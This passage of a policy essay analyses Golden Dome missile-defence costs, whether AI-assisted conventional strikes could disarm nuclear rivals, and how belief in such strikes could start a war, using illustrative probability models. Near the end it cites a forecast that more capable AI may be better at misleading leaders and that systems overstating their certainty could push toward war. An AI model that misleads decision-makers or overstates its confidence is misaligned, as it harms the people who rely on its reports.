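- 7,800 interceptors in orbit, able to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time
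- 180 long-range ground-based interceptors at three sites
- 192 SM-3 Block IIA interceptors at four sites
- 35 regional sites with THAAD and other shorter-range interceptors

The orbital layer accounts for $743 billion of the total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the budget office as saying each satellite would last only about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. Without this layer the cost would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but the system would no longer do what the order requires.

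Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. He says that outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings that could correct them. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026) cites a calculation that stopping ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles would take 40,000 orbital interceptors, with one shot at each missile. The budget office estimated 7,800, even though it allowed two shots at each. Small changes in the assumed burn time, release time and interceptor speed can produce differences of this size.

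Lighter satellites would be cheaper but may not work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) found that satellites this small couldn't carry enough propellant to catch a missile during boost. At best, they could attack objects in midcourse, where they would face the same decoys as ground-based interceptors.

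The orbital interceptors are still at an early stage. By August 2026, 12 companies had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that passes the next stage. Guetlein told Congress in April that the Pentagon wouldn't produce orbital boost-phase interceptors unless they were "affordable and scalable". Aviation Week called this a change in tone.

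The programme's funding is also uncertain. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reports that it had committed 90 per cent of its funding by August, and DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that it was still running on 2026 money in November. According to the Arms Control Association, Senate majority leader John Thune indicated in September that the further $18 billion Trump requested for 2027 was unlikely to come through. In Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026), a former defence official doubts that the programme will survive a change of president. Speakers at the seminars that Ayala Arboleda and Sooi summarise were more confident, because they had heard of private support from both parties in Congress.

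The budget office's version would have 372 interceptors in its two midcourse layers. The table shows how many of the 60 surviving warheads would get through on average, assuming each interceptor could reach any warhead and has a 0.7 chance of success.

| Midcourse interceptors | Warheads that get through, no decoys | Warheads that get through, nine convincing decoys each |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (GMD today) | 29 | 57 |
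| 120 (the earlier example) | 5.4 | 52 |
| 372 (the budget office's version) | fewer than 0.1 | 34 |

The budget office says that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm its version of the defence. In theory, the same system would stop almost all of 60 warheads launched without decoys, but more than half would get through if they were launched with good decoys. Against an attack of that size, the ability to recognise decoys therefore matters more than having 372 interceptors rather than 120.

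### What battle-management software adds

Guetlein has called command and control Golden Dome's "secret sauce". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* names Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen Hamilton among the companies working on Golden Dome's AI, data processing and command systems. The existing US command network, Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC), combines data from satellites and radars and passes targets to the weapons. In a June 2025 test, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and sent the data through C2BMC to GMD, which simulated an intercept.

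One shared track for each object prevents batteries from wasting shots on the same warhead. Suppose 60 crews each have one interceptor with a 70% chance of hitting, and each picks a target at random from 60 warheads. About 22 warheads will have no interceptor aimed at them, and about 30 will get through. If software assigns each crew a different warhead, about 18 will get through. The software can also choose the battery with the best angle or the most interceptors left.

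Firing again only at the warheads that the first shots missed saves even more interceptors. The defence fires 60 interceptors, expects 18 warheads to survive and fires 18 more interceptors at those. This leaves the same 5.4 expected hits but uses about 78 interceptors instead of 120. If there were time for a third round, five or six more interceptors would cut the expected hits to 1.6.

But the defence's sensors have to identify which warheads the first round missed. If they wrongly reported a tenth of those warheads as destroyed, there would be 6.7 hits after the second round instead of 5.4. The American Physical Society notes that the United States has never tested GMD in this way. The society also doubts that the system's sensors can reliably confirm a warhead's destruction.

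Faster decisions would help orbital interceptors most. In Lair and colleagues' model, cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the constellation needed for the Chinese silo field from about 33,000 interceptors to 23,000. For four fast-burning North Korean missiles, the number falls from about 9,100 to 3,800. A 15-second release time would require highly automated command and control, leaving no real time for a person to decide. The system might then fire at a peaceful space launch. An enemy could also launch cheap, unarmed rockets to make it waste interceptors.

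Machine learning might recognise some decoys, for example by how they spin or cool. But it needs a measurable difference between decoy and warhead, and a balloon around the warhead is meant to hide those differences. As with decoys for mobile launchers, the software might first encounter the best missile decoys in a real war.

### Russian and Chinese defences

Russia has 68 short-range interceptors around Moscow, which carry nuclear warheads because the Soviet designers didn't expect to hit a target directly. Even if each interceptor destroyed a warhead, they could not stop all of the roughly 90 warheads on one American submarine. China has tested midcourse interceptors several times since 2010, but outsiders know little about how many it has deployed, if any. The American Physical Society concluded that both countries' defences currently have little strategic relevance to the United States.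 A Russian or Chinese first strike would therefore have to destroy almost all American nuclear forces before launch, including the submarines.

### Would a limited defence strengthen deterrence?

Golden Dome could meet its supporters' aims without stopping a full Russian attack. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that the United States should reduce its vulnerability to nuclear coercion by Russia and China. Russia might, for example, consider firing two warheads at an American base as a warning, hoping that Washington would back down. If four interceptors engage each warhead, the chance that either gets through is under 2 per cent. Russia would have to fire many more to be confident of a hit, and the United States would be much less likely to treat a large salvo as a limited warning. The Heritage Foundation (2026) adds that a defence with several layers has more than one chance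 to intercept.

Critics reply that interceptors able to stop a two-warhead warning strike could also stop part of a retaliation. The American Physical Society says that one use people may see in a limited defence is to make a pre-emptive American attack easier. According to The New Republic, Guetlein has also said that "left of launch" counterattacks, which destroy or disable missiles before they launch, will be a core component of Golden Dome. This makes it harder to present the programme as purely defensive. A defence that can stop small attacks but not large ones might also push an enemy towards a large one.

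The supporters' case is strongest for a small system. Forty-four interceptors could stop a warning shot but would barely reduce a retaliatory strike of 60 warheads. If the United States had several hundred interceptors, Russia and China would have to consider that their decoys might fail. An American president planning a first strike would have to be nearly certain that the decoys would fail, but the American Physical Society found no US system that had proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

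## Whether the parts add up to a disarming strike

An attacker could do well at each part of a first strike and still suffer devastating retaliation, because the weapons that any one part misses may be enough to retaliate that heavily. A few calculations with invented numbers show how close to perfect the whole strike has to be.

### A strike that is 99 per cent effective

Suppose the enemy has 300 missiles, slightly fewer than Russia's land-based intercontinental force, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch. On average three survive. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

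Missile defence improves the odds. Suppose each missile carries three warheads, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. A missile does no harm if the attacker destroys it, or if it survives and the defence stops all three of its warheads. The chance of this for all 300 missiles is:

(0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9³)^300 ≈ 0.44

The attacker is therefore more likely than not to suffer at least one nuclear explosion. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates, with the same missile defence.

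| Chance of destroying each missile | Missiles that survive on average | Chance that none survives | Warheads that land on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.09 | 92% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 0.9 | 44% |
| 95% | 15 | almost zero | 4.5 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | almost zero | 9 | 0.03% |

For a 99 per cent chance that no warhead lands, the attacker would need about a 99.988 per cent chance of destroying each missile, which allows roughly one failure in 8,000 attempts. In the earlier example, three Tomahawks per silo gave only a 93 per cent chance, and the results against Iran's mobile launchers were far worse.

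An average can also hide the few missiles that decide whether the strike succeeds. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy 290 of the missiles but has only an even chance against each of the other ten, because they are hard to find. It destroys about 98 per cent of the force on average, yet the chance that no warhead lands is only about 23 per cent. Better weapons against silos wouldn't improve that chance.

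### One mistake that spares 30 missiles

Failures in a real strike would not all be independent. Suppose the software that combines the sensor data labels one type of launcher as a construction vehicle, and the mistake spares 30 missiles. They launch 90 warheads, and about nine land. The chance that none lands is less than one in 10,000.

If planners put the chance of such a mistake at 10 per cent, on top of the 1 per cent failure rate for each missile, the average number of warheads that land doubles from 0.9 to about 1.8, while the chance that none lands falls only from 44 to 40 per cent. This hardly changes the odds of complete success, but it adds a real chance of a much larger disaster. Extra weapons don't remove that chance. Even if the attacker cut the other failures to one in 10,000, the chance that no warhead landed would still be just under 90 per cent.

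Shared errors can also make a strike look more tempting. Suppose the only thing that can go wrong is a single mistake, with a 10 per cent chance of sparing 30 missiles. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent instead of 5. A reckless leader might prefer that gamble, but it would depend entirely on the planners' 10 per cent figure, which would be an estimate of the chance of a mistake that nobody had noticed.

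Battle management reduces some errors by comparing many sensors and giving every unit the same picture, but this also makes shared errors more likely. Ten intelligence teams working separately probably wouldn't all misjudge the same vehicle in the same way, whereas ten units that take their targets from one database all get its mistakes. The error at the school in Minab involved a single wrong record, but a program could misidentify every copy of a decoy that is new to it. A single system also gives the defender one place to attack. If Russian hackers corrupted the data for one type of launcher, they might protect all the launchers of that type.

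The strike and the missile defence may also depend on the same satellites and software. If the failure that hid the 30 missiles also cut the interception rate from 90 to 50 per cent, 45 warheads would land instead of nine.

An attacker can reduce these risks by having separate teams check the targets with different software and sensors. But the teams will sometimes disagree, and the attacker may have only minutes to decide which is right before the launchers move.

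### Bunn and Tsipis on uncertainty

The classic account of this problem comes from a debate about nuclear missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began testing more accurate warheads, and many Americans feared that it could soon destroy most of the 1,000 US Minuteman missiles in their silos. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) argued that these fears assumed an almost flawless attack. Caution led American planners to assume a capable enemy, but a cautious Soviet planner would have to consider the worst plausible result of an attack as well as the expected one.

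The calculation started with two perfectly reliable warheads aimed at each silo, which would destroy 86 per cent of the silos. If only three-quarters of the warheads worked, the figure would fall to 72 per cent. Debris from the first explosions could destroy or deflect later warheads, lowering the figure to 65 per cent. If accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo hardness all turned out somewhat worse for the attacker than expected, only 45 per cent would be destroyed. None of these four changes alone would have cut the 72 per cent figure by more than six points.

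Their most important distinction is between random and shared errors. Random errors in 2,000 warheads average out, like 2,000 rolls of a die. But if the same error affects a whole group of warheads, "the attack provides only a single trial" for that group. For example, if a map puts one silo 20 metres south of its true position, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos too.

A 20-metre error didn't matter for the Soviet warheads, which could destroy a silo from about 300 metres away. But Snyder puts a Tomahawk's lethal radius at about 9 metres, so nearly every missile aimed at that field would miss unless its image matching corrected the error.

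In other ways a conventional attacker would have fewer problems than the Soviet planner. Conventional explosions don't create fireballs and huge debris clouds that destroy later warheads. Bunn and Tsipis accepted that moderate uncertainties stop mattering much once a weapon is about twice as accurate as it needs to be. If the Soviet warheads had been twice as accurate, the attack would have destroyed more than 80 per cent of the silos even in unfavourable conditions. If Snyder's accuracy figure is right, his Tomahawk has that kind of margin. The argument from shared errors therefore applies better to modern conventional weapons than the argument from random errors does.

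According to pimpale, a secret US government study, also from 1983, found that under generous assumptions the new American MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The two studies considered different attackers and weapons, but the gap between 45 and 100 per cent shows how much such results depend on their assumptions.

### Why nobody can rehearse the whole strike

Testing could reduce the uncertainty, but realistic tests are scarce even for a single missile. Bunn and Tsipis reported that the United States typically made 25 to 30 test flights of a new intercontinental missile, then five to ten a year. It moved each missile from its silo to California and fired it at a Pacific lagoon where the weather was unusually calm. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, though many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever tested a silo against a real nuclear explosion.

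An attacker would need far more evidence for a whole strike. To be 95 per cent confident that the strike would work at least 90 per cent of the time, the attacker would need 29 realistic rehearsals in a row without a failure, but it can't hold even one against the enemy's real forces.

An attacker can practise some parts of a disarming strike, such as firing cruise missiles at a copy of a silo, following one submarine for a month, or running its software on last year's satellite images. But in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that an attacker can't safely test malware on an enemy's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. It would have to practise on a model. If its intelligence about the network was wrong, the model would contain the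 same mistake, and the rehearsal wouldn't reveal it.

### The claim that enough conventional weapons already exist

In 2024 Plesch and Galileo argued that the United States and its allies already had a "plausible present day capacity" to pre-empt Russian and Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons. They challenged the common assumptions that cruise missiles and aircraft are too slow, that radars would detect them in time, that these weapons can't destroy hardened targets, and that missile defences couldn't stop the missiles that survived the strike.

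Their replies on speed and detection depend mostly on how well the defender watches its borders. On hardened targets, they point to Tallboy and Grand Slam, British Second World War bombs that destroyed concrete bunkers by exploding beside them and shaking the ground. They also cite a warhead from the American company Raytheon that penetrated 5.7 metres into a 6-metre block of reinforced concrete. Snyder's calculations support them on this point, if his assumptions hold. On missile defence, they cite unexpected successes in Ukraine and the Middle East, but those defences faced shorter-range missiles.

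Plesch and Galileo divide land-based launchers into "easy to reach" ones, such as those near China's coast, and "hard to reach" ones deep inland. They put about 150 Russian and 70 Chinese launchers in the hard group, the farthest of them about 2,400 kilometres inside Russia and 2,500 inside China. They set 4,400 Tomahawks and 3,500 JASSMs against these 220 launchers, or about 36 missiles for each.

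The 7,900 missiles would be plenty for stationary targets within range. But in the earlier example of a launcher last seen half an hour earlier, the attacker needed about 400 warheads to cover the road it might be on. At that rate, all 7,900 missiles would cover about 20 launchers.

Many of the missiles also have too short a range. According to the report's appendix, about 60 per cent of the JASSMs are the original version, which flies 370 kilometres. An aircraft would have to carry one about 2,000 kilometres into Russia to reach the farthest targets. Plesch and Galileo accept that some aircraft might launch from inside Russian or Chinese airspace, but they leave it to later research to estimate how many would survive.

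They suggest that 40 fighters could shoot down 200 of the escaping missiles during their ascent, firing about ten air-to-air missiles at each. They call this estimate oversimplified, but its figures are also inconsistent. Firing 2,000 air-to-air missiles would take 250 F-35A fighters, since the appendix says each carries eight, and every fighter would have to be within about 100 kilometres of the right launchers.

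The target list is out of date as well. China now has 320 silos for its new missile alone.

Plesch and Galileo describe their work as a scoping study and its evidence as "compelling – if not conclusive". The study leaves out AI, cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles and drones. It also leaves others to calculate the chance of destroying each target, without which nobody can work out the odds for a whole strike. The study is part of a disarmament project that Plesch leads at SOAS University of London, and a serious threat strengthens the case for disarmament, so Kahn's warning about motives and feasibility estimates applies here too. Still, Plesch and Galileo make a good case that analysts should include conventional missiles when they assess whether a nuclear force would survive.

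In a later article, Galileo acknowledges the sceptics' reply that hardened silos, hidden submarines and duplicated forces still preserve a second strike. He says the main change is in how safe leaders believe their forces are, more than in any proven ability to carry out a disarming strike. This claim is weaker than the 2024 claim and much easier to defend.

### The case that deterrence survives AI

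Winter-Levy and Lalwani also wrote an essay in Foreign Affairs on what AI will mean for nuclear deterrence. They expect deterrence to survive but warn that this is uncertain.

One argument against the possibility of a disarming strike is that a defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. A country facing an excellent missile defence could also bypass it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could try to smuggle a nuclear device into a port.

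Lalwani also asks how a president would respond if an AI system listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons and rated the list as certain. A president who acted on it would be staking the country's survival on information that nobody could fully check beforehand. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

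They mostly assume a nuclear strike, so this last point is weaker for a conventional one. A conventional strike would be an easier moral choice for the president but less likely to succeed.

What counts as success is disputed. Winter-Levy explains that many academics consider destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal almost pointless, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policymakers, however, have long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. In the table above, about nine warheads still land after the 90 per cent strike, which would be damage limitation at best.

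Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about very fast AI progress. There could be a dangerous period if one country turned AI into military advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. In one respect, Winter-Levy worries more about improvements in analysis than about new hardware, because they could be invisible. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors, but it might not notice software that found its launchers in images the United States already had. It would then have no reason to hide the launchers elsewhere.

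They expect bureaucracy to narrow such windows, since armed forces take time to test new technology and revise their plans. The evidence from Maven is mixed. The Pentagon replaced the system's language model within months, which is fast for a military, but replacing a model that assists analysts is much easier than trusting a new system with a disarming strike.

Their case also relies on defenders using the countermeasures they have. Decoys left in a warehouse won't protect a launcher parked in its garrison on the day of the attack. All six of China's missile submarines were in port on one day in March 2026.

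### The case that a large AI lead breaks it

The opposing argument centers on a surprise attack in peacetime and comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He wrote both the long blog post, under the username pimpale, and the later, shorter article, so neither is independent support for the other.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, that country wins.

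That illustration assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but elsewhere in the article he predicts roughly a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Firing two at each of the missile's three warheads would cost the defender $6 million, even if the missile carried no decoys. After a first strike, the attacker would need interceptors only for the missiles that survived, but it would have to buy them in advance without knowing how many missiles would survive.

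Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of the present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their products by about 70 to 80 per cent.

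Pimpale thinks much of this remaining cost could fall too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. The point is fair for specialised parts, but it matters less for a product that a factory makes by the thousand, because the design cost is already spread over many units.

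The difference between a threefold and a tenfold saving could decide whether his plan is affordable. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If each lasted five years, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes for its design, the United States would have to replace 20,000 a year. At the office's average of $22 million each, this would cost about $440 billion a year. A tenfold saving would reduce that to $44 billion, which the United States could afford. With a threefold saving, this one part of the plan would still cost nearly $150 billion a year.

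His scenario also uses nuclear weapons. Submarines near the enemy's coast would launch missiles that arrive in under ten minutes, carrying accurate, low-yield warheads meant to keep deaths in the tens of thousands. Cruise missiles can't arrive that fast, so the scenario isn't evidence that a conventional strike could work. But the cheap satellites and interceptors he describes would also help a conventional attacker.

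### AI progress and the time it takes to build things

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming capability after gaining a large enough lead in AI. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. When he wrote, he said AI could complete one-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and he expected it to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s.

That forecast already looks too slow. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress extends beyond software. Pimpale noted in a June 2026 article that OpenAI had already made discoveries in mathematics and physics.

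If AI good enough for Pimpale's scenario arrived in 2028, his two to five years would end between 2030 and 2033. But faster thinking doesn't shorten every stage of a weapons programme. In a ten-year programme with six years of design and paperwork and four of building and testing, making the first part ten times faster would still leave 4.6 years, and even instant design and paperwork would leave four. Pimpale himself writes that the speed of experiments would eventually limit development. The upper end of his estimate is therefore plausible, but two years would require much faster factories, launches and tests as well.

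Current programmes move more slowly than that. President Trump ordered orbital interceptors in January 2025, and flight tests are not due to start until 2027. An emergency programme could go faster, but replacing 20,000 interceptors a year would mean launching about 55 a day, the equivalent of nearly two Starlink networks every year.

The length of the lead matters even more. Pimpale put America's lead over China at about seven months. If the United States needed two years to build its new weapons, China would have equally good AI for the last 17 months and could use it to design its own decoys, submarines or interceptors. A lead of several years would be much more dangerous. Pimpale thinks such a lead could develop because governments may stop AI secrets from leaking between laboratories and better AI helps to build still better AI.

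Russia has no strong AI industry, so it is further behind. Pimpale expects it to rely on freely available models several years behind the best, but in late 2026 the leading freely available models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind. Russia may find it harder to turn these models into working military equipment than to obtain them.

The attacker would also face a growing arsenal. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) cites Pentagon projections that China will have more than 1,000 warheads in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. If the enemy in the opening example doubled its force from 300 missiles to 600, the chance that no warhead landed would fall from 44 per cent to about 20. Even that figure assumes the attacker could buy enough extra weapons and interceptors to keep its success rates the same.

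## How belief in such a strike could start a war

Belief in a disarming strike can start a war even if the strike would fail, because leaders have to act on what they expect to happen. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that this supposed "missile gap" helped to bring about the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks AI makes such errors more likely. A government can count a rival's missiles and ships, but it has no comparable way to measure how well the rival's software would work in battle.

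A government may wrongly believe that it can disarm its rival, or may fear a disarming strike that its rival could never carry out.

### When striking first looks like the smaller loss

Suppose a leader in a crisis has only two choices, to strike now or to wait. In a simple model, the leader strikes if:

q × D2 > D1

Here q is the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. D1 is the loss, mostly from retaliation, if the leader strikes first, and D2 is the loss if the enemy strikes first. A crisis that ends peacefully counts as no loss. The leader therefore strikes when q is greater than D1/D2.

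In this example, D2, the loss if the enemy attacks first, is 100. If the enemy's nuclear forces are well protected, D1, the loss from striking first, might be 90, so the leader would strike only if the chance of being attacked seemed higher than 90 per cent. If an AI system then reports that it has located nearly all the enemy's launchers, and advisers conclude that D1 is now 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A leader who puts the chance of an enemy attack at 40 per cent would have waited before the report, because waiting had an expected loss of 40 and striking a loss of 90. After the report, striking looks better because its expected loss is 30, while that of waiting is still 40.

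Nothing about the enemy has changed. If the report is wrong, a strike still brings a loss of 90, and the leader has chosen that over an expected loss of 40.

A sensible leader would doubt the report. If it has only an even chance of being right, the expected loss from striking first is 60, and the leader should still wait. At a 40 per cent risk of attack, the leader would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of the report before striking made sense. An AI system that overstates the certainty of its reports could therefore be as dangerous as one that gets the locations wrong.

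Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot because he expects the householder to think that. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

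Suppose each of two leaders thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other wants to attack, and a 25 per cent chance that the other will attack out of fear if it doesn't want to. Each then puts the total risk of attack at 40 per cent. If each would strike first only when that risk reached 90 per cent, both wait. If the threshold falls to 30 per cent, both have a reason to strike, even if neither wanted a war. If each knows that the other's threshold has fallen too, the 25 per cent estimate is probably too low.

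The model leaves out several things that hold leaders back, including the taboo on starting a war, especially a nuclear one. If breaking that taboo counts as an extra loss of 50, the threshold in the example rises from 30 to 80 per cent. A conventional strike might carry a much smaller penalty. If the penalty were 5, the threshold would be 35 per cent, and the leader who feared a 40 per cent chance of attack would strike.

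Domestic politics can push a leader toward war or away from it, because voters or rivals may punish a leader for looking weak or for starting a war. Leaders can also disperse their forces, negotiate or back down, and most would try one of these before attacking a nuclear power.

But peace may also bring losses. If waiting meant losing something worth 20, such as an ally's territory, the threshold in the example without a taboo would fall from 30 to 12.5 per cent. A leader who is already losing a conventional war has less to protect by waiting.

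### Temptation in the stronger state

A stronger state might attack because AI has made its leaders underestimate D1. This could happen without any AI in the nuclear command system. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But an estimate of the enemy's vulnerability would come from planning and intelligence.

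A map of located launchers can mislead a leader even if every point on it is correct. If the software has found 190 launchers and intelligence agencies think the enemy has 200, the attacker seems to be missing only ten. If the enemy really has 250, the attacker is missing 60. Showing the leader how accurate the 190 points are would not reveal this error.

The map of enemy launchers would also go out of date within minutes as they moved. Singer notes that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, but there was time to reject them. A president who is told that all the enemy's launchers are in view, but only for the next half hour, would have to decide before anyone could check the claim properly.

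SIPRI (2025) argues that recommendations from an AI system whose reasoning is opaque can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, thinks overconfidence could make leaders overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's nuclear infrastructure is to a first strike. Calabria adds that better AI might not solve this, because a system that makes fewer routine errors may also be better at misleading people. That is plausible, since people stop checking a source that is nearly always right. But it is a forecast, and Calabria's policy brief isn't based on a case in which AI led a government to overrate a nuclear first strike.

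Singer gives good reasons to doubt that a leader would hand the decision itself to a machine. Leaders are confident in their own judgement and guard their authority. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. But a president can insist on making the decision personally and still take the estimate of D1 from a staff that got it from software. Singer's argument doesn't rule out this danger, which is the more likely of the two. He himself suggests that a leader who believed their military AI was 85 per cent better than the enemy's might feel invincible.

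A state might also strike because it expects to become vulnerable later. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. In the model, q would then be the chance of an attack at any time in the coming years, which can be much higher than the chance of one this week. The argument is weaker if Geist is right that AI will help the side that hides, because the state may then never become vulnerable.

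### Use-or-lose fear in the weaker state

A weaker state may worry that it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Manpreet Sethi (2026) writes that military uses of AI have raised fears of a splendid first strike. Galileo adds that perceived vulnerability can be as destabilising as actual vulnerability, because deterrence depends on each side's confidence that its forces would survive under worst-case assumptions.

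Worst-case planning means that the same estimate of a first strike's chances can reassure one government and alarm the other, without either being unreasonable. Suppose everyone agrees that an American disarming strike on Russia would have a 5 per cent chance of success. An American president would see a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe and decide against it, but a Russian planner would see a one in 20 chance of losing the whole deterrent and demand countermeasures.

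But a frightened state might not fire. A conventional disarming strike would destroy its weapons and leave most of its cities standing, while a nuclear first strike on the United States would bring nuclear retaliation. If losing the arsenal counts as a loss of 60 and suffering retaliation as 100, D1 is greater than D2, and striking first is never the better choice in the model. The use-or-lose argument was stronger when analysts expected the disarming attack to be nuclear and to kill millions.

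The argument for using nuclear weapons before they are destroyed is stronger if leaders believe that a disarmed government would soon be overthrown, because they would then see losing the arsenal as losing everything. They might also fire only one or two weapons as a warning, hoping to stop the attack without provoking full retaliation.

More probably, a frightened government would stop short of launching but take steps that make a later launch easier. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks fear of fast, AI-driven conventional warfare could push states towards launching on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to launch. These steps protect against a disarming strike, but they also make it easier for a false alarm or a rash officer to start a nuclear war. The other side may see the preparations without knowing why they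 were made, and raise its estimate of q.

### Misreading a conventional war over Taiwan

The third path to war arises from entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or command links, so that an attack on one also affects the other. It can lead to war even if no state is tempted to strike first or plans to disarm another.

It also requires one great power to bomb another's territory. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2021) accepts that the risk of nuclear escalation may make such bombing unlikely, but finds enough plausible ways it could happen that the chance isn't zero. Most analysts use a war over Taiwan as their example.

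Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American conventional campaign could threaten China's ability to retaliate. She also argued that Chinese leaders at war would probably take an especially pessimistic view of the damage. They could reasonably fear that the United States was attacking their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to attack them with nuclear ones. Limited nuclear use might then seem their least bad option, despite China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

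Suppose Chinese missiles are hitting American bases in Japan and Guam, and the United States responds by attacking China's 300 or so DF-26 launchers, perhaps a third of which have a nuclear mission. If American forces destroy 90 without being able to tell the nuclear launchers from the conventional ones, about 30 will be nuclear. American commanders would see the result as 90 fewer launchers threatening their bases, while Chinese leaders would see it as the loss of nearly a third of their nuclear DF-26 force.

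Galileo considers American strikes on the command posts and communications of China's missile force, or electronic disruption of them, to stop conventional launches. China's nuclear missiles share those networks, so Beijing might interpret such an attack as the start of a campaign against its nuclear deterrent. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might also find missile submarines in the same waters.

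AI could make the misreading more likely in two ways. First, it speeds up the campaign. If American forces struck 1,000 targets in a day, as they did in Iran, Chinese leaders might learn of losses to their launchers, radars and command posts within hours, before any diplomat could explain them. Second, it could steer attacks towards shared targets. Weapon-assignment software favours high-value targets, and a command post has a high value if many missile units depend on it. Unless planners program the software to treat nuclear links differently, it will rank them like any other target.

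The Americans could misread China too. In *Limiting Damage or Damaging Stability*, Tong Zhao (2012) examined a deliberate American conventional strike on China's shorter-range nuclear forces during a Taiwan war. He concluded that many weapons would survive, partly because China keeps missiles in deep tunnels, and that the United States would struggle to find out how many. It would therefore watch nervously for retaliation, and might mistake Chinese crews moving surviving missiles to safety, or even emergency teams responding to the attack, for preparations to launch. It could then feel pressed to strike again. Zhao's weapons data are old, but this problem would remain as long as the United States could not be sure what had survived.

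China might hold back. It has built 320 silos for a new intercontinental missile since Talmadge wrote, so losing some DF-26s would now threaten a smaller part of its deterrent. Horowitz points out that nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, and that even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. But he makes an exception where conventional attacks could put shared command systems at risk.

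Washington could try to avoid the problem by sparing anything with a nuclear role. It would then have to leave about 200 conventional DF-26 launchers free to fire, because they look like the nuclear ones. It could also assure Beijing that it was not attacking China's deterrent. But it would give the same assurance if it were attacking the deterrent, so Chinese leaders would have to judge by what was being destroyed.

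### How people treat automated advice

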